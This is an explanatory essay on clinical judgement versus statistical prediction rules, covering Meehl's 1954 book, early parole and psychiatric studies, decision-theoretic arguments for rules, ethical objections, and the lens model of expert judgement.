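# Statistical rules versus expert judgement in decisions under uncertainty

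## The question and how it arose

Parole boards, doctors, admissions committees and employers have to predict from limited information how a person will turn out. They can read the file, perhaps talk to the person, and form a judgement, or they can apply a fixed rule that turns the facts in the file into a score. Researchers have compared the accuracy of the two methods since the 1920s, mostly in psychology, medicine and criminal justice. The modern argument over what the comparisons mean began in 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

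Parole in Illinois is a convenient example because the state used both methods on the same prisoners. Parole is supervised release before the end of a prison sentence, and a board deciding whether to grant it has to predict whether the prisoner will keep the conditions. The sociologist Ernest Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, listed the information available to the Illinois board: a psychiatrist's report, a parole officer's report on the job and home waiting for the prisoner, a detailed criminal history in Chicago cases, and a hearing with the prisoner. From 1933, an official with the title of sociologist and actuary also scored the prisoner on facts such as his work record and earlier convictions, and told the board what share of past parolees with similar scores had violated parole. At Joliet prison the share ranged from 1.5% in the safest group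 to 76% in the worst.

Burgess wanted board members to keep using their own judgement, because they could not tell from the table which men in a 30% group would fail. That leaves open what the board should do when a man from a group in which 85% fail makes a good impression at his hearing. It would help to know which kind of prediction has been right more often.

### Two ways of combining the same facts

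Clinical judgement, in this literature, means combining information about a case informally, in the head or in discussion with colleagues. The term comes from clinical psychology but also covers the judgements of judges, recruiters and parole boards. A mechanical rule is a fixed procedure that always gives the same output for the same inputs. An actuarial rule is a mechanical rule derived from recorded frequencies of past outcomes, as the Illinois table was. Many mechanical rules are not actuarial. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the example of a tax credit that depends on fixed income thresholds, which nobody derived from a study of outcomes. Older writers often call all mechanical rules "actuarial" or "statistical".

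These definitions concern how someone combines information, not how it was collected. A psychologist who looks over a sheet of test scores and forms an impression is using clinical judgement, even though the data are numbers. If a clerk adds up psychiatrists' ratings of their patients, the method is mechanical, even though each rating is a psychiatrist's judgement. An expert can therefore be indispensable for observing and recording information even when a rule would combine it better.

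Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces a passage from Meehl's book about a study in which skilled case readers rated several fairly complex factors from the records of first interviews. A crude formula combined the ratings into an index, which correlated 0.52 with later ratings of progress in a fresh sample of 47 cases. The same readers also predicted progress directly from the same interviews, but their predictions had no validity and the readers did not agree with one another.

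### What makes a comparison fair

In a fair comparison, the rule and the clinicians must predict the same cases, because otherwise one of them may get easier ones. Studies most often fail to ensure this when they let clinicians answer "doubtful" on hard cases but require the rule to predict every case. Grove and Meehl (1996) excluded such studies when they gathered 136 comparisons for *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

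They also required that the rule have either the same information as the clinician or only part of it. Unequal information is acceptable in this case because the bias favours the clinician, so it may explain a clinician's win but not a loss or a tie. The clinicians had more information in a majority of the 136 studies, and the rule never had data that the clinicians lacked.

Cross-validation protects against the opposite bias, which favours the formula. A formula fitted to a set of cases picks up chance features of that set along with real patterns, so it predicts those cases better than it will predict new ones. Cross-validation therefore tests the formula on cases that were not used to build it. The case readers' index, for instance, correlated 0.62 with progress in the sample used to build it and 0.52 in the new sample.

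Finally, Meehl insisted on judging both clinicians and statistical rules by counting how often their predictions come true. A clinician may reach a prediction in a way no formula could reproduce, but anyone can still check how often predictions of that kind are right. Recht thinks this condition nearly settles the comparison in advance.

### Measures of accuracy

The studies report accuracy in several ways, and an invented example can show how these measures differ. Ten men leave prison on parole. A rule gives five of them a 20% risk of violating parole and the other five a 60% risk. One man in the first group and three in the second then violate it.

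The hit rate is the share of predictions that turn out right. If a risk above 50% counts as a prediction of violation, the rule is right about four men in the first group and three in the second, a hit rate of 70%. A hit rate means little unless one knows how common the outcome is, because predicting success for all ten men would have scored 60% without distinguishing between them.

Correlation measures how closely predictions and outcomes move together, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). It is negative when they move in opposite directions. Here the correlation is 0.41, so the predictions account for about 17% of the variation in outcomes (0.41 squared).

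Discrimination is how well the predictions rank the men. Pairing each of the four violators with each of the six others gives 24 pairs. In 12 of them the violator had the higher stated risk, in 10 the two men tied, and in 2 the violator had the lower risk. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives 17 out of 24, or 0.71. This is the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and what happened. The rule gave the groups risks of 20% and 60%, and they violated at those rates, so its calibration is perfect. If it had given 40% and 80%, the hit rate, the correlation and the AUC would be unchanged, but every stated risk would be 20 points too high. A board that only wants to release the safest half of its prisoners would still make the same choices, but a board that refuses anyone above a 30% risk would refuse everyone, including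 the group that violated at 20%.

### Burgess and the Illinois parolees

The first known comparison came out of a parole scandal in Illinois. In 1926 inmates escaping from a prison there killed a deputy warden, and police searching his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole. The governor appointed a commission of outside experts, and Burgess wrote his study for its 1928 report (Stevenson and Cox, 2026, *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*).

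Burgess examined 21 factors in the files of 1,000 parolees from each of three prisons, including type of offence, work record, age and nationality. Some were loose labels for a man's "social type", such as hobo or ne'er-do-well. Stevenson and Cox trace the choice of factors partly to the eugenic criminology of the period. According to Schuessler's *Parole Prediction* (1955), a man earned one point for each factor on which his subclass had violated parole less often than average. Burgess then added up the points, giving every factor the same weight.

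Later accounts of the contest with the prison psychiatrists differ on the numbers. Meehl's book gives 1,000 cases and two psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl correct the number of cases to 3,000 and mention three psychiatrists. Recht also gives 1,000 cases and two psychiatrists, but reports different hit rates for the tally than Meehl did. Burgess's own table, which Schuessler reprints, explains most of these differences. The study covered 3,000 men, but the table covers 1,000, and its nine groups and range of violation rates match the Joliet table that Burgess described in 1936. Meehl's hit rates follow from the table if seven or more points count as a prediction of success, and Recht's follow if the threshold is ten. Two is the safer number of psychiatrists, because Meehl reported separate percentages for two and nobody gives any for a third.

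| | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Tally, line at 7 points | 76% | 69% |
| Tally, line at 10 points | 86% | 51% |

Grove and Meehl say that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. This is true with the line at seven, but with the line at ten, the tally equals or beats each psychiatrist on both counts. The tally also covered every man, while the psychiatrists set aside an unknown number as doubtful. Picking men at random would have done about as well as the first psychiatrist's 30%, since 28.5% of all the men in the table violated parole.

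The tally had its own advantage, though, because Burgess tested it on the same men whose records had determined which subclasses earned a point. Grove and Meehl consider the resulting inflation of its accuracy negligible, since there were so many cases, the factors were chosen beforehand and no weights were fitted. They seem right about the size of the effect, but the tally was still not cross-validated. It ranked the men fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.79 calculated from the table. But with a cutoff of seven points it misjudged 243 men in 1,000, only about 15% fewer than the 285 that a blanket prediction of success would have misjudged. Schuessler reports an average reduction of only 16% across 22 published parole tables, so Burgess's was typical.

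### Wittman's patients and Sarbin's students

In 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items ranged from the duration of the psychosis to highly interpretive ratings of character in Freudian terms. Wittman weighted the items by judgement, based on the importance earlier studies had given each one. The hospital's psychiatrists made their own forecasts at a conference before treatment began, and staff judged the results at a meeting afterwards.

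Grove and Meehl read the hit rates off Wittman's graph. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale was right for about 90% and the psychiatrists for about 52%. Among the 139 who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. The scale did worst on the 31 patients who improved slightly, where it was right for 46% and the psychiatrists for 34%. Over all 343 patients, the rates were roughly 81% for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl suspect that the outcome ratings were not independent of the staff's earlier forecasts, which would have favoured the psychiatrists. Wittman's study is the clearest early case of a mechanical rule working on clinical material, because the scale's items were the sort of impression that psychiatrists formed every day.

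Sarbin's 1943 study came closest to a fair test and had the least dramatic result. The subjects were 162 freshmen who entered the arts college of the University of Minnesota in 1939, and the criterion, or outcome to be predicted, was their grades at the end of the first quarter. A clerk put each student's high school rank and college aptitude score into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers, along with further aptitude and achievement tests, an inventory of vocational interests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's background, and an interview.

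For the 89 women, the counsellors' predictions correlated 0.69 with grades and the equation's 0.70. For the 73 men, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.45. Meehl wrote in 1954 that there was no significant difference between the methods. In 1996, Grove and Meehl called the men's gap significant and put it at 8% of the variance, which is the difference between the two squared correlations. The earlier reading is more cautious and probably better, because with 73 students each of the men's correlations has a standard error of about 0.1, as large as the gap itself. On either reading, the counsellors' extra tests and interview produced no measurable gain in accuracy over a clerk applying the equation to two numbers.

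### Meehl's book

Freud's work drew Meehl to psychology as a schoolboy, but he trained at Minnesota under behaviourists who rejected Freud's ideas. The book grew out of lectures he gave in 1947, when it was still respectable to deny that statistics could apply to a single person. The psychologist Gordon Allport had argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80% chance of reoffending, because he is certain either to reoffend or not. Meehl had some sympathy with this argument, and he spent much of the book on the logic of how clinicians reach conclusions about individuals. His practical question was narrower: given a fixed set of data about a person and a short list of possible outcomes, which way of combining the data predicts better?

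In the chapter on evidence, Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were. In all but one, the actuarial predictions were about as accurate as the clinicians' or more accurate. These included the studies by Burgess, Wittman and Sarbin, and one by Melton in which 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen. Eleven of the counsellors did worse than a two-variable equation, and the other three did better, but not significantly. Henry Chauncey supplied a closer comparison from Harvard in 1936. Three members of the dean's office and an equation each predicted the grades of 100 freshmen. All four correlations were in the 0.60s, and the equation's was the second highest. Grove and Meehl note that the statistics in the one study favouring the clinicians were inflated and that Meehl should have scored it as a tie.

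Meehl's conclusions were more guarded than their reputation suggests. Recht summarises them as saying that statistical prediction was never worse, but in 1954 Meehl declined to go even as far as Sarbin had and called for research into "the classes of situations in which each method is more efficient". He pointed out that nearly all the studies predicted one of three things: success in training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Little was known about how good the clinicians were. Some of the equations had not been cross-validated, but about half of the rules that combined several variables used weights set by judgement or other crude means, which handicapped the statistical side. Only five studies scored the clinicians individually, so the averages in the others could have concealed a consistently superior clinician. Meehl doubted that choosing the best clinician in each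 study would change the tally much.

In an essay soon after the book, Meehl said that theory and his own experience as a psychotherapist had persuaded him that clinicians have certain unique powers. He allowed that a clinician may notice a rare, decisive fact that no table includes, such as a broken leg, and by Recht's account he thought clinical skill indispensable for open-ended questions. The book did not claim that clinicians were useless or that a formula could replace their work with patients in person.

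The book prompted many new comparisons, which Gough reviewed in 1962, Sawyer in 1966 and Goldberg in 1968. Practice changed more slowly. In 1955 Illinois was still the only state that routinely collected and used actuarial data on parole, and Stevenson and Cox find no other state using such an instrument until the 1960s. Prediction tools spread widely through criminal justice only from the 1980s. Meehl wrote in 1986 that no other controversy in social science had produced such uniform results, and he returned to the subject with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in 1989. Meta-analyses in 2000 and 2006 both found far more studies favouring mechanical prediction than clinical prediction. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contribution, concluded that nobody had significantly improved on his conceptual analysis in the half-century since. In 2025 Recht tried to explain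 why statistical rules keep outperforming experts, and in 2026 Stevenson and Cox examined the ideas about criminals that the first parole scores drew on.

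## The case for letting the rule decide

Based on the comparisons, Meehl and three other psychologists, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and William Grove, argued that when a tested rule predicts better than professionals do, institutions should follow it, even if the professional handling the case disagrees.

### One case, one decision

Grove and Meehl give the example of Jones, who has applied to dental school. An equation predicts that he will do well, and the dean's committee, looking at the same facts, predicts that he will do poorly. The school cannot both admit and reject him, so it has to go against one of the predictions. They say that in most settings the two methods disagree in a sizable share of cases. If the school wants students who will do well, it should follow whichever method has been right more often.

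If two methods make yes-or-no predictions about the same cases, the one with the better overall record must also be right more often when they disagree. Suppose an equation and a committee each predict success or failure for 100 applicants and agree about 80 of them. On those 80 they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their records comes from the other 20, where exactly one of them is right each time. If the equation predicts 70 of the 100 outcomes correctly and the committee 64, the equation must have been right in 13 of the 20 disagreements and the committee in 7.

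That is still an average over all the disagreements, so the committee might usually be right in some recognisable kind of case and do badly in the rest. Grove and Meehl accept this possibility, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had examined it. At the end of his 1954 book, Meehl considered a clinician who says that this case is different, or that he feels surer this time. Meehl proposed counting how often the clinician is right when he says this, and ignoring him if he still does worse than the table.

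Many professionals reply that they need not choose between the methods because they use both. Grove and Meehl agree that both are useful in research, where clinical experience may suggest what to put into a formula and a committee may learn something from statistics. They deny that this helps with a decision about one person when the two methods disagree. They quote the statistician Kendall's joke about well-meaning people who, when one side says the earth turns from east to west and the other says it turns from west to east, suggest that it does a little of each.

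The joke is slightly unfair, because people can average predictions. If the equation gives Jones a 70% chance of success and the committee gives him 40%, the school could settle on 55%. But a fixed formula for averaging is itself a mechanical rule, with the committee's estimate as one of its inputs. If the committee instead looks at the equation's figure before deciding, it is using clinical judgement with one more piece of information. Either procedure will sometimes disagree with the equation alone, and the school will still have to check which has been right more often.

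When the two methods are equally accurate, Grove and Meehl favour the rule because it usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that reaching a decision through a case conference in the Veterans Administration cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. In one of their own examples, though, the rule cost more. A commercial computer interpretation of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, cost about $30, while a clinician earning $30 an hour typically interpreted one in 10 to 40 minutes, for $5 to $20.

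### Why the best rule cannot lose

The forced-choice argument relies on past records but does not explain why rules tend to have better records than experts. Recht offers an explanation from decision theory, adapting an argument that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945.

Each person has recorded data and a later outcome y, which is 1 if he violates parole and 0 if he does not. A forecaster makes a prediction p for each person. A scoring function S(p, y), chosen in advance, measures how bad each prediction was. The forecaster's performance is the average score over everyone, and lower is better.

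The prediction may depend only on the recorded data, so two people with identical data must get the same prediction. Now sort everyone into groups with identical data, and let q be the share of a group for whom y is 1. The average score within the group is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

The overall average is the average of these group scores, weighted by group size, so the forecaster does best by choosing the best p for each group separately. The best p depends only on q and the scoring function, because nothing else appears in the expression apart from p itself.

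The Brier score, a common measure of forecast error, is the squared difference between the prediction p and the outcome y, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If every case in a group gets the same prediction p, and the event happens in a fraction q of them, the group's average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can change only the first term, which is zero when p equals q, so the best prediction for each group is its own outcome rate.

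For example, take two groups of 100 parolees. In the first, 20 men violate parole, and in the second, 60 do.

| Predictions for the two groups | Brier score, first group | Brier score, second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 10% and 80% | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.225 |
| 40% for everyone | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Inconsistency worsens a score as much as a steady error of the same size. Suppose a board member gives half of the second group a 40% risk and the other half 80%, for reasons unrelated to who will violate. His predictions average 60%, which is correct for the group, but each one is 20 points off, and his score is 0.28.

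Different scoring functions can lead to different predictions from the same rates. If only the number of correct yes-or-no predictions counts, it is best to predict success for the whole first group and violation for the whole second group, which is correct for about 140 of the 200 men. A board might instead consider it three times as bad to release a man who violates as to hold a man who would have kept the conditions. Releasing someone from the first group then carries an average penalty of 0.6 (0.2 × 3), against 0.8 for holding him, so the board should release him. If the board thinks a violation is five times as bad, the penalty for releasing him rises to 1.0 and it should hold him. The board has to supply these values, but the best decision then follows by arithmetic. Recht calls this "metrical determinism".

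The derivation requires a short list of possible outcomes and data that someone can record in a fixed form. The future must resemble the past, or old rates will not apply to new cases. Everyone must also agree to judge predictions by their average score, a condition Recht himself later criticises.

The proof also assumes that the clinician has the same data as the rule. A board member who notices something at the hearing that is not in the file may be able to tell which men in a group will fail. If someone records what he noticed, the groups become finer and the proof applies again. The proof therefore cannot show that a rule will do as well as a clinician who has extra information. Studies like Sarbin's provide evidence that it can, because the counsellors had extra information and still did no better than an equation.

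### The best rule and the rule one has

The derivation uses q, the true rate in the group whose outcomes are being predicted, but nobody knows q in advance. Grove and Meehl make the same point with an imaginary Omniscient Jones, who knows the best formula for a given population, while the statistician and the clinician can only approximate it. Grove and Meehl say the statistician is sure to come closer "if the job is done properly".

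A statistical rule is less certain to beat an expert when its rates are estimated from few cases. If an actuary estimates the second group's 60% rate from only ten earlier parolees, the estimate will typically be off by about 15 points, which adds 0.024 to the Brier score on average. A board member who always says 70% adds only 0.01 and so does better than the actuary. With 100 earlier parolees, the actuary's error adds only 0.0024 on average, and the actuary does better than the board member.

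Groups with identical data soon become too small for this. Ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 possible groups, as Grove and Meehl point out, so even Burgess's 3,000 parolees would have averaged only about three to a group. Most practical rules therefore add up points or weights instead of looking up an exact group, which introduces new errors if the importance of one fact depends on another. Recht also warns that a rule can have too few cues, too many or useless ones, and that data about people are often incomplete. The derivation guarantees only that some rule does at least as well as any other use of the same data, so a parole board still has to test its own rule.

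### Objections to using rules on individuals

The oldest objection, made by Allport, is that group frequencies do not apply to a unique person. Bishop and Trout, two philosophers who defend prediction rules, trace this puzzle to Charles Peirce in 1878. If 99 of 100 cards are red, the next card is still either red or not, and the other 99 cannot change that. In *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* (2002), they report that people who resist the rules usually admit that a rule will be right more often in the long run, but deny that one should believe it in the case at hand.

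Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once. He can choose a six-chamber revolver with five live rounds or one with a single live round. He will either live or die, but he would be foolish to think that the choice does not matter. This answers Allport, because it shows that a frequency can guide a single choice even though only one outcome will occur.

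But the revolvers are simpler than a parole case, because everyone agrees on what to count. A prisoner belongs to many groups at once, such as men of his age, men convicted of burglary and men with a job waiting, and each group has its own violation rate. Philosophers call the choice of group the reference-class problem, and Grove and Meehl accept that it is real. They illustrate it with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. They start with the death rate for white men aged 75. His damaged heart valve raises the figure, his daily five-mile walk and having quit smoking lower it, and his thickened heart muscle raises it again. Each figure is a correct frequency for some group. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest group with enough cases to give a stable rate, but stability is a matter of degree, so his proposal does not pick out one group.

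The reference class problem doesn't seem to favour the clinician, who also learns from earlier cases. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill, whom Recht quotes, pointed out in 1952 that if every patient were truly unique, doctors could not base treatment on what they had seen in other patients either. A doctor who is reminded of three former patients is also using a reference class, though a very small one. However, the problem does mean that nobody has a single true actuarial risk. Two sound rules that include different facts can give the same man different risks, and a board with both rules would have to compare the rules' track records.

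Grove and Meehl also answer the objection that a formula from one clinic may not work in another. They argue that a formula with a large lead can lose some of it and still be ahead. If it was 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies and drops by 10% in a new clinic, it is probably still more accurate than the clinicians there. Those clinicians also bring habits of judgement from the various other places where they trained. A trainee or clerk can check the formula in the new clinic by tallying its hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

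In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, a chapter of their 2005 book *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout discuss a harder case, in which the rule hasn't been tested where it would be used. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide is a 12-item scale that researchers developed mainly on violent psychiatric patients at one Canadian institution. It also proved reliable for other groups, including criminals in the United States, but as far as Bishop and Trout knew, nobody had tried it in India. They argue that someone who had to predict violence there, with no time to test the scale, should still use it. It might do worse than in Canada, but the alternative is unaided judgement, and there is no better reason to expect that to work in an unfamiliar setting.

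Borrowing a formula is a reasonable bet if the alternative is guesswork, but the argument is weaker as a general defence of borrowed formulas, because Grove and Meehl's 10% loss is only an illustration. They had no measurement of the usual loss and knew of no evidence that it cancels the formula's advantage. A borrowed rule may also lose its calibration while still ranking people correctly. In a place where violation is less common, it would then overstate the risk, and a board with a fixed cut-off would hold too many people. A board that borrows a rule therefore needs the local tally.

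Some clinicians accept the studies but believe that they are better than the clinicians in them. Grove and Meehl ask what would justify this belief if, say, only one or two clinicians in 100 had beaten the formula. The proportion is sometimes higher. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) cites a study by Libby in which 9 of 43 judges predicted bankruptcies better than the ratio of assets to liabilities alone, and 3 matched it. Some of the nine may have been lucky, and a loan officer can't know that he belongs among them unless he has kept a record of his own predictions. Dawes says that people who claim better experts would have won, but don't produce any such experts, are arguing "from a vacuum".

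Finally, clinicians say that they want to change behaviour, not just predict it. Grove and Meehl reply that choosing a treatment involves predicting that it will make a good outcome more likely. This is true even of a therapist deciding whether to stay silent or offer an interpretation. But most of these rules make a different kind of prediction. A table of past parolees shows how often men like Jones violated parole under ordinary supervision. To decide whether he should have extra supervision, the board needs to know how much it would reduce his risk, and the reduction might be largest for men in a middle group. Wang and colleagues, whom Recht quotes, complain that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem does not help anyone find better interventions. Grove and Meehl are right that the clinician needs a prediction too, but evidence that a rule predicts violations better than clinicians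 do does not show that it chooses treatments better.

### Whether ignoring the better method is wrong

Parole and admissions decisions have serious consequences, and Grove and Meehl conclude that using the less accurate method to make them is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical". Robert Holt, one of their main critics, who had argued with Meehl for decades, partly agreed. He wrote in 1986 that it is foolish, and at times unethical, for clinicians to act on the belief that they can still predict anything better than a suitably programmed computer.

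Dawes makes the case with graduate admissions. He once overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her because of mere numbers, without an interview. "How can they possibly tell what I'm like?" she asked. Dawes answers that they cannot, and that an interview would not have changed that. Her grades summarised three and a half years of work, and he thinks it conceited to expect to learn more from a half-hour conversation. He also points out that if a department admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score, who may have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

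Others object that deciding by formula is cold and treats people as objects. Grove and Meehl reply that a doctor can choose penicillin because of the statistics and still be kind to the patient. They borrow Thomas Aquinas's idea that loving someone means willing that person's good. They argue that a professional who chooses a less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the patient for the sake of his own feelings, which violates Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends.

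An accurate diagnosis is usually good for the patient, but an accurate prediction that a man will violate parole keeps him in prison. That prediction benefits possible victims and the safer prisoners whom a less accurate board would have held instead. Accuracy still matters morally in such cases, but mostly because it is fair to others, as in Dawes's point about exceptions, rather than because it serves the person's own good, as in Aquinas's idea.

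Dawes later took the argument further in *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2022. He argues that professionals in psychology are not justified in using a rule to inform their own judgement, and that where a well-validated rule is superior to professional judgement, professionals should take no part in the prediction.

Susienka, writing in *Philosophy of AI*, objects to leaving life-altering decisions to artificial intelligence. When a court sentences someone to life in prison, or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, Susienka argues that respect for that person requires someone who appreciates what is at stake to make the decision and communicate it. Beyond the need for somebody to blame for mistakes, Susienka holds that people have a responsibility for one another and give up part of it when they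 hand over such decisions. In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham use cases from criminal sentencing and the evaluation of schoolteachers to describe several ways algorithmic decisions can fail to respect people. They also describe "laundering one's agency", in which people use an algorithm to distance themselves from a morally suspect action.

Both objections are compatible with the rule being more accurate. They conflict with Dawes less than they seem to, because he wants professionals to withdraw from the prediction, which is only part of a decision. A judge could accept that a defendant has a 30% risk, decide whether that justifies detention, and explain the decision to him in person. That would satisfy much of what Susienka asks for. It would not satisfy someone who thinks respect also requires the judge to form her own view of what the defendant will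 do. If she does, her extra errors will harm the defendant or the public.

### Bishop and Trout on good reasoning

Bishop and Trout think that the success of prediction rules should change philosophers' account of good reasoning. They criticize epistemic internalism, the view that whether a belief is justified depends on things the believer can in principle know, such as whether she has good reasons for it or whether it fits her evidence. They imagine someone who knows the research and has to make a prediction about a person. She can use a simple formula that gives every cue equal weight, or she can weigh the evidence herself, as experts do. Bishop and Trout claim that an internalism meant to guide action will often tell her to weigh the evidence, although she knows that this is harder and less reliable. They call such advice "epistemic masochism". They think a parole board, for example,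 would often do better to ignore most of its evidence.

An internalist can answer this fairly easily. The woman knows the formula's record, which is excellent evidence for trusting its prediction, so fitting her beliefs to the evidence leads her to the formula anyway. A more modest warning still holds, that feeling one has understood a case or considered everything relevant is a poor sign of accuracy. Bishop and Trout recommend committing to a policy in advance, just as an alcoholic does better to stay away from the bar than to sit in it going over reasons not to drink.

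*Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgement* proposes Strategic Reliabilism, a theory that judges ways of reasoning by how reliable they are across many problems, how easy they are to use, and how much the problems matter. Stich (2006), in a review, sympathises with the book's attack on traditional epistemology but finds a gap in its foundations. The book moves from psychological findings to advice by assuming that poor reasoning tends to have worse long-run results than good reasoning, which it presents as an empirical claim. Testing that claim would require an independent way to tell which reasoning is good. Relying on results would be circular, and relying on intuition would not work because many of the rules the book recommends are so counterintuitive.

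Stich adds that false beliefs sometimes have better results than true ones. Shelley Taylor and colleagues found that HIV patients who were unrealistically optimistic coped better and their infection progressed more slowly. This is a problem for a general theory that ties good reasoning to both truth and good outcomes. It matters much less for parole boards and admissions committees, whose mistakes about risk rarely benefit anyone.

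A reviewer of the same book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* questions how carefully Bishop and Trout treat their evidence. They claim that unstructured interviews make predictions worse, call this one of the most robust findings in psychology, and cite four studies. The reviewer found that the first, from 1947, had mixed results for military training schools and that two others covered only medical schools. The reviewer could not trace the fourth because the citation was wrong. Interviews might be more useful for choosing salespeople or teachers. This criticism of their claim about interviews is fair, but the wider case for rules does not depend on those four studies.

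The reviewer also complains that Bishop and Trout mostly consider two policies, departing from a rule whenever you think you can do better and never departing from it. A third policy is to follow the rule unless the reasons against it are very strong. Bishop and Trout do allow something like this when an expert has a well-tested theory of the subject. Their example is a rule that estimates the extent of prostate cancer from the patient's age, a blood test, a tissue sample and a scan. Doctors understand why three of these four are informative, so a doctor who knows of a relevant fact that the rule omits may have good grounds to depart from it. Parole boards have no comparable theory of why men violate parole, so Bishop and Trout would rarely let them overrule a tested scale.

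## How simple formulas outperform experts

No clinician can predict better than the best possible rule using the same data, but many of the rules that outperformed clinicians were far from the best possible. Burgess gave every factor one point, and Wittman set the weights by judgement. Psychologists explain the success of such crude formulas mainly by noting that experts apply their knowledge inconsistently from case to case, and that a formula with quite inaccurate weights can predict almost as well as the best one.

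### What experts contribute

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study separates how experts code evidence from how they combine it into an overall judgement. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They coded nine features of each slide and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) puts the average correlation between ratings and survival time at −0.001. Yet the features the pathologists had coded did predict survival once Einhorn combined them in a regression equation, which chooses the weights that best fit the outcomes.

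The comparison is slightly unfair to the pathologists, because they rated severity and may not have meant their ratings as forecasts of survival. Still, one would expect patients with more severe disease to die sooner. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, takes the study as evidence that people are good at choosing and coding information but poor at combining it. He makes the same point about chess, where a grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to consider.

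### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured judgement as a lens, with the criterion on one side, the judgement on the other, and the cues between them. In the 1960s other psychologists turned this picture into an equation that shows where a judge loses accuracy.

Suppose a board member estimates the risk of several hundred prisoners from the same list of cues, and the outcomes later become known. A researcher fits one regression equation that predicts the outcomes from the cues, and another that predicts the member's estimates from the same cues. Four correlations then describe his performance:

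- Re, or predictability, is the correlation between the outcomes and the first equation's predictions. It shows how much a weighted sum of these cues can reveal about the outcome.
- Rs, or consistency, is the correlation between the member's estimates and the second equation's predictions of them. It is 1 if he always weights the cues in the same way.
- G, or matching, is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. It is high if his weights resemble the best ones.
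- C is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is positive if prisoners tend to do worse than their cues suggest when he is more pessimistic than his usual weights imply. He may have noticed a fact that is not on the list, or a combination of cues that a weighted sum misses.

His achievement, the correlation between his estimates and the outcomes, is then

achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²)).

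Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these figures for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. On average, G was 0.81, Re 0.79, Rs 0.80 and C 0.05. Putting the averages into the equation gives

0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.05 × √((1 − 0.79²)(1 − 0.80²)) = 0.51 + 0.02 = 0.53.

The average achievement was actually 0.55, because multiplying averages does not give exactly the average of the products.

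If the judge kept the same weights but applied them with perfect consistency, Rs would be 1 and the C term, which had contributed only 0.02, would vanish. His achievement would then be 0.81 × 0.79, or 0.64. If he also used the best weights, it would be 0.79. So inconsistency lowered the average judge's achievement by about 0.09, and imperfect weights lowered it by another 0.15.

Most of these tasks were laboratory exercises, and in many of them the judges could learn over repeated trials. Average achievement was only 0.44 in tasks where they could not. The published version of Karelaia and Hogarth's paper, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers and also reports fairly high average achievement.

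Rs is an imperfect measure of consistency. A judge who consistently applies a complicated rule, such as counting youth against a prisoner only if he has no job, will also have a low Rs, because his judgements don't fit a weighted sum. If his rule is a good one, it raises C, and the low average C suggests that good complicated rules were uncommon.

### Replacing judges with models of themselves

In judgemental bootstrapping, a researcher asks an expert to judge a set of cases, fits a regression equation to the judgements, and then uses the equation in place of the expert. The researcher does not use the actual outcomes to fit the equation. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States, proposed using such equations to find out how corn judges reached their judgements.

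In 1970 Lewis Goldberg published a test with 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged from MMPI profiles whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. For 26 of them, a model of the psychologist's judgements was more accurate than the psychologist. Wiggins and Kohen asked graduate students at Illinois to predict other students' first-year grades from ten facts about each, and a model of each judge's predictions was more accurate than the judge.

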